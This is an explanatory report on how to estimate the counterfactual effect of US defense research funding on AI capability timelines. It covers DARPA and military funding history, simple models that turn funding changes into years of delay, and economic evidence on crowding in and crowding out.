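# Measuring the counterfactual effect of defense research funding on AI capability timelines

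## What it means for defense money to speed up AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build systems able to reason, learn, solve problems and understand language. It took shape in the United States in the 1950s, and military agencies soon became its main funders. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of the field's funding, the Defense Department's research agency provided most of the nation's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, repeats a report that the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

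This evidence shows who paid for the research, but not how much later AI would have arrived without their money. Funding records look the same whether someone else would have made a discovery the next year with other money or it would have taken decades longer.

The counterfactual effect of defense funding is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For AI, the natural unit for this difference is time. A capability timeline gives the dates at which AI systems reach given levels of ability. If a machine first performed some task in 1976, and none would have done so until 1980 without defense money, the counterfactual effect is four years. Historians can look up the first date, but they have to estimate the second, and their estimate depends on which funding they assume was missing.

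Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, makes an extreme claim in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist." The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital electronic computer, from 1943, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. Hersch argues that nobody else could have filled the gap, because Allied bombing destroyed the German experiments and Britain built its Colossus code-breaking computers in secret and destroyed them in 1945. But teams in both countries were working on similar machines within a few years of each other, and war and secrecy stopped them. For Hersch's claim to hold, nobody anywhere could have taken up the idea again in eighty years. It is much easier to believe that the computer would have arrived some years later. Colossus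 was also a wartime government project, so removing only American defense money would have a different effect from removing all military money.

### Four possible outcomes

Acceleration means that a capability arrives earlier than it would have without the funding. A plausible example is the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic and is often regarded as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw had it working by the summer of 1956. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up after the war. RAND also supplied the computer, one of the first modern machines in the country. Without RAND, Newell and Simon would probably have had to wait for a machine, though nobody knows how long.

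Funding can also redirect research, changing which problems or methods researchers work on without necessarily raising the overall pace. In its later speech-recognition programs, DARPA tested every team each year on the same tasks, and the teams quickly adopted whatever had worked best. The National Research Council notes that this may have narrowed the range of approaches. Historians disagree about how far military sponsors steered AI in its first decades. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that the field became part of a Cold War project of high-technology defense. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column describes the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the military's money to their own obsessions. Newell's recollection fits Haigh's view better. He said that his work with Simon followed their business school's research agenda, even though the Air Force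 and the Navy paid for most of the work.

Defense funding can also displace other funding, which economists call crowding out. Other funders withdraw, or never come forward, because the government is already paying. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field, and companies paid their own researchers. If the Navy had offered the $7,500 first, the foundation would have kept its money and the workshop would have met in the same summer. Historians would now count the workshop among the Navy's achievements, even though the Navy's money would have had no counterfactual effect on its date.

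Finally, defense money can delay AI by drawing people to a method that fails. Military agencies were early backers of machine translation. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA, issued a damning report on its progress, and American funding dried up. If the early money drew linguists and programmers into methods that could not work on the computers of the day, and the collapse in funding then scared sponsors away from better methods, useful translation came later than it would have with a smaller, steadier effort. Haigh uses the story to illustrate the danger of relying on a few funders, and does not claim that the episode delayed translation. Showing a delay would require knowing what those researchers would otherwise have done.

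These outcomes can occur together. A program may speed up one capability by hiring people away from work on another, which is then delayed. A historian who studies only the funded project will miss the delay.

### The agencies and the kinds of money

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) has funded university science since 1946, including early AI research. With the Air Force, it supported Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s. It also helped pay for the early work of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

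The other is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The Defense Department created it in 1958, partly in response to the first Soviet satellite (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2021). It was called ARPA until 1972 and again for a few years in the 1990s, but people now usually call it DARPA for every period. The agency runs no laboratories. Its program managers, who generally stay for three to five years, pay universities and companies to do the research and may choose projects without the outside peer review that NSF requires. In 1962 DARPA opened an office for information processing, which turned AI from a handful of small projects into a large field.

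The effect of defense money on AI depends on what kind of work it funds. Basic research seeks a fuller understanding of a subject, while applied research aims at a practical use. Development uses existing knowledge to produce prototypes and working systems, and procurement is the purchase of finished equipment. The Pentagon's budget codes for research and development follow this order, from 6.1 for basic research and 6.2 for applied research to upgrades of systems already in the field. The first three codes, which cover nearly all of DARPA's spending, made up only 13 percent of the department's research and development account in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

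Early computing depended on defense procurement, which is easy to overlook in a history of research. IBM's first commercial computer, the 701, went almost entirely to government agencies and defense contractors, and IBM staff called it the "Defense Calculator". During the 1950s, the company earned more from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defense network, than from its standard computers. AI researchers used the resulting machines, but a list of AI grants would include none of this money.

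Histories of the period often say that the military supplied about 80 percent of federal research money in the 1950s, and official figures support this. National defense took 84.9 percent of federal research and development (R&D) funding in fiscal 1955 and 80.9 percent in 1960, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant for National defense*. But most of that money went to developing products such as missiles and aircraft rather than to science. In fiscal 1956, development took 71 percent of all federal R&D money. The table shows the Defense Department's share of each kind of spending, using NSF data from the Aerospace Industries Association's *National Technology Support* (1971). The department's share of the total is slightly below the national defense figure because a separate agency handled atomic weapons work.

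| Fiscal year | All federal R&D | Applied research | Basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 76% | 63% | 38% |
| 1960 | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| 1965 | 47% | 47% | 16% |

So "80 percent of research" is wrong if research means science. The figure also covers only federal money. Industry paid for about a third of all American R&D in 1960, so defense accounted for roughly half of the total.

For AI, though, the averages probably understate the military's importance, because the basic research column covers every science from medicine to physics, and computing was expensive and had few other sponsors. NSF had no directorate for computer science in the 1950s and 1960s and made few grants for computing research, partly for political reasons. Bonvillian's *The Connected Science Model for Innovation* describes how President Truman vetoed the first bill to create the foundation in a quarrel over who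 would control it. He signed a law creating it in 1950, nearly three years later. By then new agencies had multiplied, and the Korean War, which began that summer, revived defense science. The foundation that opened was much smaller than its planners had wanted. With less military research money, America might have had a bigger civilian funder, so a counterfactual for the 1950s should allow for the possibility that civilian money would have replaced some of the Pentagon's.

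### Four questions for every case

Sorting a historical case into these outcomes takes evidence on four points:

1. Who else was working on the problem, and with whose money?
2. What was the bottleneck?
3. What changed after the money arrived or left?
4. How soon would others have got there?

When AI was founded in the mid-1950s, quite a few people outside the military were interested in it. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had published papers on chess-playing machines in 1950, and in 1953 he brought Minsky and John McCarthy, later the organizer of the Dartmouth workshop, to work with him there. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM helped write the Dartmouth proposal. If military money had vanished in 1956, private sponsors might therefore have replaced it. That had become less likely by about 1960, when an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI. DARPA opened its information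 processing office two years later, so its funding cannot have caused IBM's loss of interest. This makes it likelier that DARPA's money added to total funding rather than displacing IBM's. However, the Air Force and Navy were already providing money by then, so the dates do not rule out displacement altogether.

A bottleneck is the input, such as computing power, data, or ideas, whose shortage determines when a capability arrives. Funding speeds up that arrival mainly when it relieves the bottleneck. Shaw had to fit the Logic Theorist into a tiny memory, which suggests that machines were scarcer than ideas. If so, the military spending that helped AI most may have been for projects unrelated to it. Haigh points out that the sums for AI look small beside those for SAGE and missile guidance. Canceling every AI grant of the 1950s might have delayed the field less than canceling the military's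 computer orders.

DARPA's arrival in 1962 certainly gave AI researchers more resources. Newell wrote in 1984 that support of that kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings." At Stanford, a larger allocation in 1965 paid for better computers and five major team projects. But money buys staff and equipment in any field, and these are only inputs. It is harder to show that the funding changed the date of a capability, because computers were improving over the same years whatever DARPA did, and a simple before-and-after comparison would credit DARPA with the effects of better hardware. What happens after a funder leaves can be more informative. If progress continues at the old rate, others were probably able to step in, although results from work already paid for can keep appearing for some time.

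The size of the effect is how much later, in months or years, others would have reached the same capability without defense funding, so any estimate has to specify the capability. DARPA's ARPANET grew into the internet, but online services also developed on other networks. France launched its Minitel network in the early 1980s, and by the end of that decade millions of French adults could bank, shop and read the news on it. America Online and CompuServe signed up millions of subscribers to closed networks. Without ARPANET, people would very likely have been shopping online at about the same time, but it is far less certain that they would have had an open network that anyone could build on. ARPANET's counterfactual effect could therefore be close to zero for online shopping and many years for an open network.

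### Who wrote the history

The record used to answer all four questions mostly favors the funder, partly because of who produced it. The National Research Council drew on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centers, and acknowledged that it had made little use of the funding agencies' files. Haigh observes that members of a few elite, DARPA-funded laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Former officials also tell success stories. Tom Kalil, who helped DARPA get the authority to hold prize races for self-driving cars, told Nextgov that the self-driving car industry "came from" those races. He may be right, but someone who helped start a program is a poor judge of what would have happened without it.

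Survivorship bias is the error of studying only what succeeded. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), a study that DARPA commissioned, documented more than 120 cases in which the agency's technology passed into use. Richardson acknowledges that the study did not attempt to document all the failures. Those 120 cases would represent a much higher success rate if DARPA had started 200 programs than if it had started 2,000. To get a fairer sample, Richardson also followed 18 programs that began in fiscal 1991, chosen without regard to how they turned out, which is rare in this literature.

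The evidence of failed projects is usually anecdotal. In the 1970s, DARPA funded research on telepathy for espionage and on a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. A director of the agency called the elephant a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could look into it. Better records would help, and government auditors have complained since 1974 that they are missing. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 150 programs that DARPA had completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It found the agency's tracking too inconsistent to reliably show how many had led to anything in use.

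Selection bias is harder to correct, because complete records would not remove it. Funders look for fields that are already promising, so the fields they choose would have done better than average even without the funding. GAO examined ten DARPA programs and found that the two most important factors for success were military or commercial demand and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. Commercial demand also attracts other investors, so the programs most likely to succeed may be the ones that needed DARPA least. In the 1960s the agency gave its AI money to well-connected groups without formal competition, so there is no list of rejected applicants to compare them with.

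Selection can work in the other direction too. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary who set up DARPA, wanted an agency to make sure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission." No other sponsor is ready to fund such projects, so when one succeeds, the counterfactual effect may be large. Richardson also found signs of many uncounted successes, particularly from the agency's early years. A historian therefore can't discount every claim by a fixed amount. Distinguishing projects that others were ready to fund from those that only DARPA would fund requires evidence from the time, such as a rival's prototype or another sponsor's refusal.

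## Turning extra research funding into months or years

A rival's prototype can show that somebody else was close to the same result, but not how many years the funding saved. Estimating that number requires an assumption about how research turns into progress. Progress might build up steadily as people work, depend on somebody happening on the right idea, or have to wait for a fast enough computer. Each assumption leads to its own formula, and the same grant can speed up progress by several years under one and not at all under another. The worked examples use round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and do not describe any real program.

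### Steady progress

Suppose a field advances gradually, and faster when more people work on it. Defense money pays for a share s of the research effort for T years. Additionality, a, is the change in total research effort per dollar of defense money. It is 1 if other funders do not react to the loss of defense money, below 1 if they replace part of it, and above 1 if some of them also leave because they were there only to build on the defense work. Removing the defense money therefore reduces effort to 1 − a·s of its old level.

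The pace of research usually falls by less than the effort does. In this model it varies with effort raised to the power λ (lambda). If λ is 1, half the effort gives half the pace. If λ is 0.5, half the effort still gives 71 percent of the pace, because some of the lost work overlapped with work that continues. Over the T years, the field gets through only T × (1 − a·s)^λ years' worth of research at the old pace, and the rest is a backlog. Once the T years are over, effort returns to what it would have been anyway and researchers work off the backlog. If research by then moves m times faster, that takes them 1/m as long. So:

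Delay = T × [1 − (1 − a·s)^λ] / m

Suppose defense money pays for half of a field (s = 0.5) for ten years (T = 10), other funders would not change their spending without it (a = 1), λ is 0.5, and later research continues at the same speed (m = 1). Without the money, the field does 7.1 years' worth of work in ten years, and later capabilities arrive about 2.9 years late. If other funders replace 60 percent of the missing money (a = 0.4), the delay drops to about 1.1 years. If they replace none of it but later research is five times faster, the delay is about seven months. Even a sponsor that pays for half of a field may therefore change when capabilities arrive by much less than the length of its program.

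For new money, let x be the addition as a share of existing effort. Effort rises to 1 + a·x, the field gets ahead instead of falling behind, and capabilities arrive earlier by:

Gain = T × [(1 + a·x)^λ − 1] / m

Increasing effort by 50 percent for ten years, with the other inputs as in the first example, brings later capabilities forward by 2.2 years. That is less than the 2.9 years lost by cutting effort in half, because each additional dollar adds less progress than the one before. Increasing effort by 10 percent brings them forward by about six months. For small increases, the formula is close to the product λ × a × x × T / m, so a 20 percent error in any one input changes the answer by roughly 20 percent.

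The weakest assumption is that research effort recovers fully as soon as the funding period ends. In the formula, even closing a field completely for ten years delays it by only ten years, because everyone returns to work in the eleventh. In practice, laboratories break up and students choose other careers. If effort stays low after the funding period, the delay keeps growing, and T should include those years too.

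Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The formula still works in this case, because a field that has lost its defense money meets the same problems as before, only later. But m has to be measured by the amount of work researchers do in a year, because that determines how quickly they make up a delay. Measuring it by the pace of chip improvement would put m at about 1. In a growing field, the effect of early funding on later dates fades. With λ at 0.5, 18 times as many researchers do about 4.2 times as much work, so a setback of 2.9 years in the early 1970s would by now have shrunk to about eight months.

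### What a doubling of effort buys

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. Trammell concludes that extra researchers help only as far as somebody can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. A commenter on the online essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* similarly wrote that a thousand research groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times. Both points are reasons to expect λ to be below 1.

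The usual starting point for measuring it is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation makes the growth rate of a technology depend on research effort raised to the power λ, with a separate term, β, for how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted it to several data sets. Their most informative case was Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024 its developers kept finding ways to reach the same playing strength with less computing, and there are daily records of how many tests they ran on proposed changes. The best fit for λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests raised the pace of improvement by about 31 percent. With this value, the 2.9-year delay in the first example would be 2.4 years.

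Stockfish is only one program, and its input is measured in computer tests, not dollars or people. Selection bias is a problem here too, because developers may run more tests when progress already looks promising. The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one.

Their attempt with the productivity of the whole American economy was less successful. Using Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014, they got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which does not rule out zero. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen almost together, so the 67 years of data provided about as much information on λ as three independent observations would have. Bloom and his co-authors had avoided the problem by assuming that λ was 1 in their main estimate.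 Their evidence that research productivity has fallen could therefore mean either that ideas have become much harder to find, or that they have become somewhat harder to find while growing numbers of researchers duplicate one another's work. The first explanation implies a larger delay when a funder leaves, because it puts λ closer to 1.

λ has hardly been measured for AI itself. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate it for computer vision, but they had only one figure for overall progress, and their 90 percent interval ran from 0.3 to 6. Economists who studied patents and national research spending got lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists such estimates, which range from about 0.1 to 0.85. In the first example, those extremes give delays of eight months and four and a half years. A λ of 0.4 or 0.5 is a reasonable middle value, but results that depend on it are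 too uncertain to quote to the nearest month.

λ may also not be a constant at all. Trammell's objection to the standard equation is that it puts no ceiling on speed: with enough researchers, progress could be as fast as you like. But no number of engineers can double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. At any given time, the tools for dividing up and coordinating research limit how much effort a field can absorb. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this limit in the past, and says that the question has barely been studied. The formulas are probably safe enough for changes of 10 or 50 percent. They are much less safe for a budget that rises tenfold in two years, where they would tend to exaggerate the gain.

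### Chance discovery

Steady progress is a poor description of a field that is waiting for one idea. Suppose instead that defense-funded groups find the idea at a rate of d per year and everyone else at a rate of o. A rate of 0.1 is roughly a one-in-ten chance each year, and at that rate the average wait is ten years. When both sets of groups are searching, the rates add up, and the average wait is 1/(o + d). Without the defense groups it is 1/o. So the expected delay from removing them is:

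Delay = 1/o − 1/(o + d)

If both rates are 0.1, the expected wait doubles from five years to ten, and the delay is five years.

This five-year average combines two outcomes. Half the time, the other groups find the idea first, so removing the defense groups changes nothing. The other half of the time, the defense groups find it first, and without them the discovery comes ten years later on average. An official deciding whether to fund the search should therefore use five years, while a historian who already knows that a defense-funded group won should use ten.

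Both figures assume full additionality, meaning that the researchers stop searching when their defense funding ends. If half of the defense groups' search continues with other funding, the remaining rate is 0.15 instead of 0.1, and the expected delay falls from five years to 1.7.

The estimate now depends on o. The main evidence comes from research on multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. Merton (1963), a later sociologist, remarked that Marxists and anti-Marxists alike had been pointing out the phenomenon for a century and a half. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his more radical hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are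 in principle multiples". On this view, when only one person seems to have made a discovery, others were working toward it and stopped when they heard it had been made. Merton cited Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later found for themselves. He also argued, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, that scientists would worry less about priority if they did not expect someone else to make the same discovery.

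If Merton is right, o is never zero. But to calculate a delay, we need to know whether it is 0.5 or 0.01, and lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't tell us because they leave out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count more systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, which makes overlaps visible, and more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 percent of proteins. Patent disputes suggest far lower rates.

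Taken literally, a rate of 2 to 3 percent a year gives very long delays. With d = 0.1 and o = 0.025, removing the defense groups causes a delay of 32 years. Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2 to 3 percent yearly chance of discovery is more likely than not to remain undiscovered for 20 years. But most papers are unimportant, and few people are looking for what is in them. Important targets attract more researchers. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10 percent, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years falls to 12 percent. The 10 percent is Clancy's guess for the sake of argument, and no study has measured it, but it is more suitable than 2.5 percent for the kind of discovery that changes when AI systems gain an ability.

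Wars are a rougher test, because they cut scientists off from one another. After the First World War broke out, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the topics that the two sides studied grew less similar each year. When the longer Cold War ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. So two large, capable communities can miss each other's results for decades. But Clancy points out that the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious dramatic effect on the quality of American work, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

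The long delays probably occurred with ideas whose importance nobody saw at the time. When everyone expects an idea to matter, many people work on it, and another funder speeds it up by months. For a project that no other sponsor would fund, o may be close to zero and a success can bring the result forward by many years. But most such projects fail, because experts are usually right about which ideas won't work.

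### Ideas that wait for computers

If a capability needs both an idea and a certain amount of computing power, it arrives only when both are available. Suppose defense funding brings the idea forward from 1995 to 1990. If fast enough computers arrive in 2005, the capability arrives in 2005 with or without the funding, so the counterfactual effect is zero. If they arrive in 1992, the effect is three years. The effect is the full five years only if they arrive by 1990.

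In this model, the combined effect of two programs is not the sum of their separate effects. If one defense program brings the idea forward from 1995 to 1990 and another does the same for the computers, canceling either one would push the capability back to 1995. Each program can therefore truthfully be credited with five years, but the two together also gained only five years.

The strict version of the model is too rigid for most of AI, where a better method lets people do the same thing with less computing power. The time an idea saves then depends on how fast available computing power grows. If an idea cuts the necessary computing power to a tenth, and available computing power doubles every two years, as in the classic version of Moore's law, people without the idea catch up in 6.6 years. If available computing power grows fivefold a year, they catch up in 1.4 years. The *International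 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold a year as the recent growth in computing power for training the largest AI models. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency, measured by the reduction in computing power needed for the same performance, improves between twofold and sixfold a year.

Recent work casts doubt on the idea, suggested by those figures, that ideas and computers contributed about equally. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor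 of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, a type of neural network common before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they estimated that the switch improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains they could account for, and both help mainly at large scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas therefore came from these two, as their benefits grew with bigger computers.

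The computing power behind notable AI models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 352 corresponds to a little over four years of growth. As a rough counterfactual, if nobody had thought of the Transformer or anything like it, the language models of 2023 would have performed about as well as Transformers trained with the computing power of 2019. Four years is a large effect for one idea, though small compared with the decades that the chance-discovery model can produce. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments behind this estimate used tiny amounts of computing power and that the estimate extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. The essay's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

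The Transformer was also unlikely to stay undiscovered. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such an idea becomes harder to miss as computers grow. On a small machine, a clumsy first version of a new method can easily lose to a well-tuned old one, and researchers drop it. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100. In the chance-discovery model, this means that o rises with computing power, which makes very long waits less likely. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. The date of an idea may therefore depend on the computing power available, and a defense agency that buys researchers a better computer can speed up both.

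Data is a third possible bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that good data may matter less for large models. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which would mean that here too, the value of new ideas depended mostly on growth in computing.

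All of this evidence comes from language models of the past 15 years, and the balance may have been different in the 1950s or 1970s. But it is still a reason not to date a capability from the year someone first wrote down the idea.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the first worked example, where the delay is 2.9 years, and changes one input at a time. The range for λ comes from the older economic studies. The other ranges are illustrative.

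| Input | Low value | Delay | High value | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense share of effort (s) | 0.3 | 1.6 years | 0.7 | 4.5 years |
| Additionality (a) | 0 | none | 1.5 | 5.0 years |
| Response of pace to effort (λ) | 0.1 | 0.7 years | 0.85 | 4.5 years |
| Later speed of research (m) | 1 | 2.9 years | 5 | 0.6 years |

Additionality has the widest range, followed by λ, and only additionality can plausibly reduce the effect to zero. The defense share, which takes up most of the space in histories of AI funding, matters less, partly because budget records usually show it fairly precisely. Economists have estimated additionality for defense research in general, but not for AI in particular.

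In the chance-discovery example, the other groups' rate also affects the delay more than the defense groups' rate does. Doubling the defense groups' rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the expected delay from five years to 6.7. Halving everyone else's rate from 0.1 to 0.05 instead raises it to 13.3. Learning more about the funded laboratory therefore improves the estimate less than learning about its competitors and their sponsors.

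Neither calculation is useful if computers were the bottleneck and defense money did not pay for them, because the delay is then zero whatever the values of a, λ and o. The date when researchers could first afford enough computing power is often easier to establish than any of these values, so it makes sense to check it first.

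## Statistical evidence on how much research defense money adds

Economists have tried to measure additionality with data on industries, firms and patents. The simplest method would be to compare industries that receive defense research money with industries that do not, and see which spend more of their own money on research. But selection bias distorts this comparison too, and can do so in either direction. Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025), in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?*, point out that a government may back regions that already invent a great deal or prop up regions that are falling behind. Helping weak regions usually makes public money look less effective than it is. Economists therefore have to separate the effect of the money from the reasons for giving it, which they call the identification problem.

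Adjusting for a laboratory's size or past patents helps only if the funder chose laboratories using facts that appear in the records. DARPA's program managers seem to know more than that. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary draft, tracks the agency's payments from 2012 to 2019. Organizations where the program manager had once worked or studied went on to produce more patents and citations than other grantees, even after adjustment for earlier patents, citations and DARPA money. The draft concludes that managers have private information about what a laboratory can do. If so, comparisons of funded and unfunded laboratories with identical records will still mistake some of that hidden ability for an effect of the money. The draft compares grantees only with one another, so it does not estimate what the money achieved.

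Awarding defense research money by lottery would solve the problem, because winners and losers would differ only by luck. Defense agencies don't do this, so economists look for situations that come close to a lottery.

### Military budgets as an instrument

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses military budgets as an instrumental variable, the standard remedy for selection bias. Governments increase defense research spending mainly because of wars and threats, and rarely because a particular civilian industry is doing well.

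The calculation predicts each industry's government funding by dividing a country's total defense research budget among industries according to their usual shares. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, the American total rose steeply. The predicted increase is therefore large for aerospace, which usually gets a large share, and almost zero for the food industry, whatever was happening in either industry at the time. The economists then measure how closely actual government funding followed the predictions, and relate private research spending only to the part that did. This excludes money that a government gave an industry because the industry was thriving or struggling.

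Moretti and colleagues applied this approach to industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to individual firms in France. On average, 10 percent more government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in (the opposite of crowding out).

The estimate is right only if a military buildup affects private research solely through government research funding. Procurement is the most obvious other route. A government that expects a war orders aircraft and electronics as well as research, and a company that expects large orders may spend more on its own laboratories even without a research contract. An analysis that ignored those orders would count their effect as an effect of research funding. This matters for early computing because IBM earned so much from military systems.

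Moretti and colleagues also found that more government money for an industry in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Canceling American defense research might therefore slow foreign laboratories too. If so, in the chance-discovery model, the rate at which everyone else finds the idea would fall along with the defense groups' rate, and the delay would be longer than the formula gives. These spillovers also make the effect harder to measure. If a foreign industry used as the comparison also benefits from the money, the difference between the two industries understates the effect.

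### From percentages to dollars

Moretti and colleagues' result is a ratio of percentages. To convert it into additionality, which is a ratio of dollars, we need to know how many dollars of private research there are for every dollar of government research.

Suppose that the government and private companies each spend $1 billion on research in an industry. A 10 percent increase in government money is $100 million. Private research then rises by 5 to 6 percent, or $50 to $60 million. Each extra government dollar adds 50 to 60 cents of private money, so total research rises by $1.50 to $1.60 and additionality is 1.5 to 1.6. In general:

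Additionality = 1 + (percentage response) × (private research ÷ government research)

where the percentage response is 0.5 to 0.6. The table applies this range to four different balances of private and government research.

| Private research per government dollar | Private money added per extra government dollar | Additionality |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.13 to $0.15 | about 1.1 |
| $1 | $0.50 to $0.60 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
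| $2.40 | $1.20 to $1.44 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| $50 | $25 to $30 | 26 to 31 |

Two published conversions of the study's result into dollars differ by a factor of about two. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, used an early draft of the study, in which 10 percent more defense research brought 4.3 percent more private research. It calculated that the $70 billion the American government spent on defense research in 2004 had led companies to spend an additional $71 billion, or about one dollar per defense research dollar. Combined with the 4.3 percent figure, this implies that companies' total research spending was about $2.40 for every defense research dollar. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) used a later draft and gave 52 cents of additional private spending per dollar.

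The $71 billion figure also applies the estimate too broadly. A percentage response describes modest changes, but ITIF applied it to the whole defense research budget. If the same percentage response held for changes of any size, canceling all government research would also eliminate all private research. In an industry where government and private research are equal, additionality would be 1.56 for a 10 percent cut, 1.63 for a 50 percent cut and 2 for complete cancellation. Nobody has observed a complete cancellation, so the last figure comes only from the formula.

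AI has been near both ends of the table at different times. In the 1960s DARPA and the military services paid for most academic work on AI, and there was little private research for them to crowd in. The first row, with additionality barely above 1, is a reasonable guess for that period. By 2026 private spending on AI is many times larger than defense spending on AI research. The last row would imply that each Pentagon dollar brings in $25 or more of private investment, which is not believable. Companies now build AI models to sell to the public, and a small change in DARPA's budget will hardly change their plans. Moretti and colleagues measured an average response across ordinary industries, which should not be applied to one where private spending so far exceeds defense funding.

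### Higher pay or more researchers

A dollar of research spending does not always buy a dollar's worth of extra research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when a government suddenly wants more research, it has to bid for people who are already working, and much of the money goes into higher salaries. American wage data fit this account, showing that government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly in defense fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The journalist Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not get the same raises, which makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

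Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Government funding that raises pay also harms companies that receive none of it. If defense contracts raise the wages of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer without a contract has to pay more for them and may hire fewer.

Crowding in and crowding out can therefore happen at the same time. Higher wages increase private research spending even if companies employ the same people and do no more research. In the industry with equal government and private spending, additionality is about 1.55 in dollars. Dividing by 1.3 to 1.5 to allow for wages reduces it to between 1.0 and 1.2 in research effort. For the example of a half-funded field that loses its defense money for ten years, this adjustment shortens the delay from 5.3 years to between about 3 and 3.6 years.

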